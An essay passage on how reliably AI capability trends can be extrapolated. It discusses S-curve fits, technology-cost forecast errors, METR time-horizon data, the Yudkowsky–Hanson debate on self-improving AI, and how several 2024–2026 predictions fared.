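For *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data to work out how much of an S-curve a forecaster needs to see to estimate its ceiling. If the data covered at least half the curve and each point was accurate to within 10 per cent, they could be 90 per cent confident that the fitted ceiling was less than 20 per cent out. But this rule only helps a forecaster who knows that the data cover at least half the curve, and nobody knows whether the data on intelligence do.

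Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that fitted curves usually level off too early and too low, especially when the data are noisy. Modis tried to correct for this when forecasting the number of American Nobel laureates, but ten years later the forecast was still 18 per cent too low. A fitted ceiling just above the latest data is therefore weak evidence that the ceiling is real.

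A visible slowdown can mislead too. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) fitted a model of Covid-19 to Spanish cases up to 29 March 2020, when the lockdown had already begun to slow their growth. The model's plausible forecasts included both an epidemic that flattened and one that kept growing exponentially. It gave only a 26 per cent chance that the existing measures would bring cases to a peak. Cases did peak around 18 April, but by then the government had tightened the lockdown.

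Perfect data would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues also simulated an outbreak with error-free data and restrictions too weak to stop the spread. With their settings, cases doubled every 1.7 days at first and would later have doubled about once a month. Someone who saw only the growing phase would still have put the chance that the outbreak was under control at 3 per cent. A bend in a curve can be the start of a plateau or a shift from fast to slower exponential growth.

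METR's time horizons, the best-known measure of AI progress, have the same ambiguity. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong analysis, compares four curves that fit the data about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches tasks that would take a person a month and tasks that would take 125 years.

| Shape of the curve | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
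|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (doubling keeps getting faster) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Even if AI systems reached the level in the last column, METR also could not confirm it the way it measured the earlier points, because nobody can time a person on a 125-year task.

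### How well technology forecasts have done

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies. For each forecast, they picked a date in the past, estimated a trend from the five yearly changes in cost before it, and projected costs up to 20 years ahead. They compared more than 6,000 of these forecasts with the actual costs.

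They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks add up over time. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error of a forecast is proportional to:

τ + τ²/*m*

Here τ is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in the estimated slope. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of one year's typical shock.

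| Years ahead | 5-year record | 16-year record | Endless record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

A longer record improves a forecast, but even an endless one would not make future shocks predictable. Once a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, error in the slope adds more uncertainty than those shocks do.

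The actual errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were larger because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Forecasts from longer records were more accurate, as expected. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress was usually a little slower than predicted. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. Using 33 years of data on solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

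This is good evidence for extending a well-measured trend by a few years. It is less useful for predicting minds far beyond ours, because the forecasts were about how cost changes over time, not how ability changes with effort. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved. Among the rest, those that improved faster did so more erratically, which suggests that forecasts about AI will have large errors. METR's plot begins with a model from 2019 and, according to Fithian, ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. If AI behaves like the other technologies, error in the estimated slope will be the main source of error when that plot is used to forecast beyond about 2033.

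A second method of extrapolation is less of a check on the first than it seems, because both can err in the same direction. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from Moore's law with those from Wright's law. When one law's forecast was too optimistic, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount.

### Moore's law when the engineers are computers

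All these forecasts assume that the causes of progress will stay much the same. Yudkowsky questioned that assumption when he met Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's graph showed Moore's law continuing at its usual pace past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the pace should stay the same once minds that powerful existed. Kurzweil replied on the spot that superintelligence would keep the law going.

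Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backwards, because engineers are the ones who increase chip speeds, and faster engineers should do it sooner. Suppose that chip speeds double every 18 months and the engineers themselves run on the chips. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and if the pattern continues, speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He didn't believe that figure, but he expected chip speeds to rise faster than the old trend.

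The calculation leaves out work that faster thinking cannot speed up. If 6 of the 18 months are spent building factories, successive doublings take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, approaching a minimum of 6. Progress would still end up three times as fast, so Kurzweil's graph would be wrong even with the delay.

Economists call this kind of objection the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. American unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, but that pattern came from a period when the central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect higher inflation, and the pattern changed. Lucas concluded that a forecaster has to model the causes of a trend, because the trend may break when its causes change.

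Hanson prefers what psychologists call the outside view, which predicts a case from how similar cases turned out. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine the details of this year's trip. *Foom Debate, Again* applies this view to AI that can redesign itself. Dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but only the arrival of humans, farming and industry suddenly raised the growth rate and kept it high, so Hanson thinks one more new factor is unlikely to do the same. He calls this history a "useful if weak" guide, and prefers concepts that economists have tested to new, untested ones.

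Yudkowsky objects that people who use the outside view, which predicts a new case from similar past ones, disagree about which past cases are similar. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose economic transitions, and an online critic chose beliefs that a new world was coming, which have always been wrong. The outside view works for Christmas shopping because one Christmas is much like another. It should work less well when the new case differs more from the past cases than those cases differ from one another. Yudkowsky also admits that a causal model leaves plenty of room for error when nobody can measure some of its quantities.

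The Lucas critique is a strong objection to extrapolating a graph of capability against date, because dates don't cause progress. It is a weaker objection to extrapolating a graph of capability against research effort. That relationship could still hold with different researchers if the measure of effort accounted for how fast and how well they think. The graph against effort is the one that matters for steepness, but its data come almost entirely from human researchers working on systems below or near the human level. Hanson's caution applies to any guess about how it continues.

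Growth can also fall below its past trend. Genewein and colleagues report that spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by nearly 10,000 and make it larger than the present world economy. They also point out that it is hard to measure early on whether AI is speeding up research more than harder problems are slowing it down.

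### Whether a bend at the human level would be a coincidence

Yudkowsky says it would be a "miraculous irregularity" if chips became much harder to improve exactly when AI systems began doing the research. One can argue in the same way that a bend in the intelligence curve at the human level would be a coincidence.

The argument that gains are unlikely to level off right at the human level is convincing when the two have unrelated causes, as they do in Go. The rules that determine perfect play have nothing to do with the limits of human brains, and the best human players turned out to be far from perfect.

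The wider the range of points where the curve could bend, the less likely the coincidence is. Suppose the steep region must end somewhere in the next 16 orders of magnitude of software efficiency, the upper end of Davidson and Houlden's estimate, and is equally likely to end in any of them. The chance that it ends in the first is then 1 in 16. If the range covers only two orders of magnitude, the chance is 1 in 2. The argument therefore works best for people who already think there is a lot of room above the human level, and it can't refute Chollet, who thinks there is little.

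It also doesn't show how far above the human level the curve would bend. Yudkowsky accepts that chips might become harder to improve at some later point, and argues only that AI researchers would make whatever gains were available before then.

The human level might also be special because AI systems learn from people. DeepMind trained a chess network on Stockfish's evaluations to play without searching, and it plays much worse than Stockfish. A system that learned only by imitating people could level off near the human level for the same reason.

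Genewein and colleagues think systems may overcome a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by learning from their own activity in simulations and in the real world. Results in mathematics suggest that this can work, but it may be harder in fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

Another reason to expect the curve to bend is that catching up is easier than leading. Japan's economy grew by about 9 per cent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, when it could adopt methods that richer countries had already developed, and much more slowly after it had caught up. AI developers have been in a similar position. They knew that human-level performance was possible, and they could pay experts for worked examples of it. They will have neither advantage when they try to build an AI that is a much better economist than any human has been.

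Both reasons suggest slower gains above the human level in some kinds of work, rather than a limit on all of them. The coincidence argument is therefore good evidence against a general barrier at the human level, but not against a slowdown in fields where AI depends on people to provide examples and grade its work. In those fields, the slope below the human level is a poor guide to the slope above it.

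### Three predictions and how they fared

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's loss figures later supported this, but AI as a whole did not plateau. The company's models kept improving because it taught them to reason, and in 2026 the loss began to fall quickly too.

In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extrapolating that trend, it predicted that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. The five years aren't over, but progress has been faster than the forecast assumed. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. Part of the change came from a new set of tasks, but even the old set gave 165 days, well under seven months.

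In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that the same data supported a plateau. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models and found that its midpoint was 6 June 2025. An S-curve levels off at twice its midpoint value, and the best time horizon in the spring of 2025 was a little under two hours, so this curve could never rise much above four hours. METR soon estimated a time horizon of more than ten hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same month as the paper.

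Ge and colleagues also offered a more careful model, which multiplies an S-curve for an AI model's basic ability by another for reasoning. The curves' midpoints are November 2024 and June 2026. A product of S-curves can look exponential as long as each new curve takes off before the last one flattens, and it levels off when no new curves follow. This model's forecasts are similar to METR's until about July 2026. METR's plot ended in May, before the forecasts diverge, so we can't tell from it which was right. Other measures, such as OpenAI's loss, showed no sign of a plateau that autumn.

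Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Still, their model shows that the forecasts depend on whether another advance as large as reasoning comes along. Modis argues that a forecast already allows for any kind of event that happened during the period it is based on. By that rule, METR's trend already includes breakthroughs. But its record starts in 2019 and contains too few advances of that size to show how regularly they arrive.

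So far, forecasts of continued growth have been more accurate than forecasts of a plateau. That is a good reason to expect growth next year, but a poor guide to how far growth will go. If a trend lasts 20 years and then stops, someone who predicts another year of growth every January will be right 20 times in a row before being wrong.
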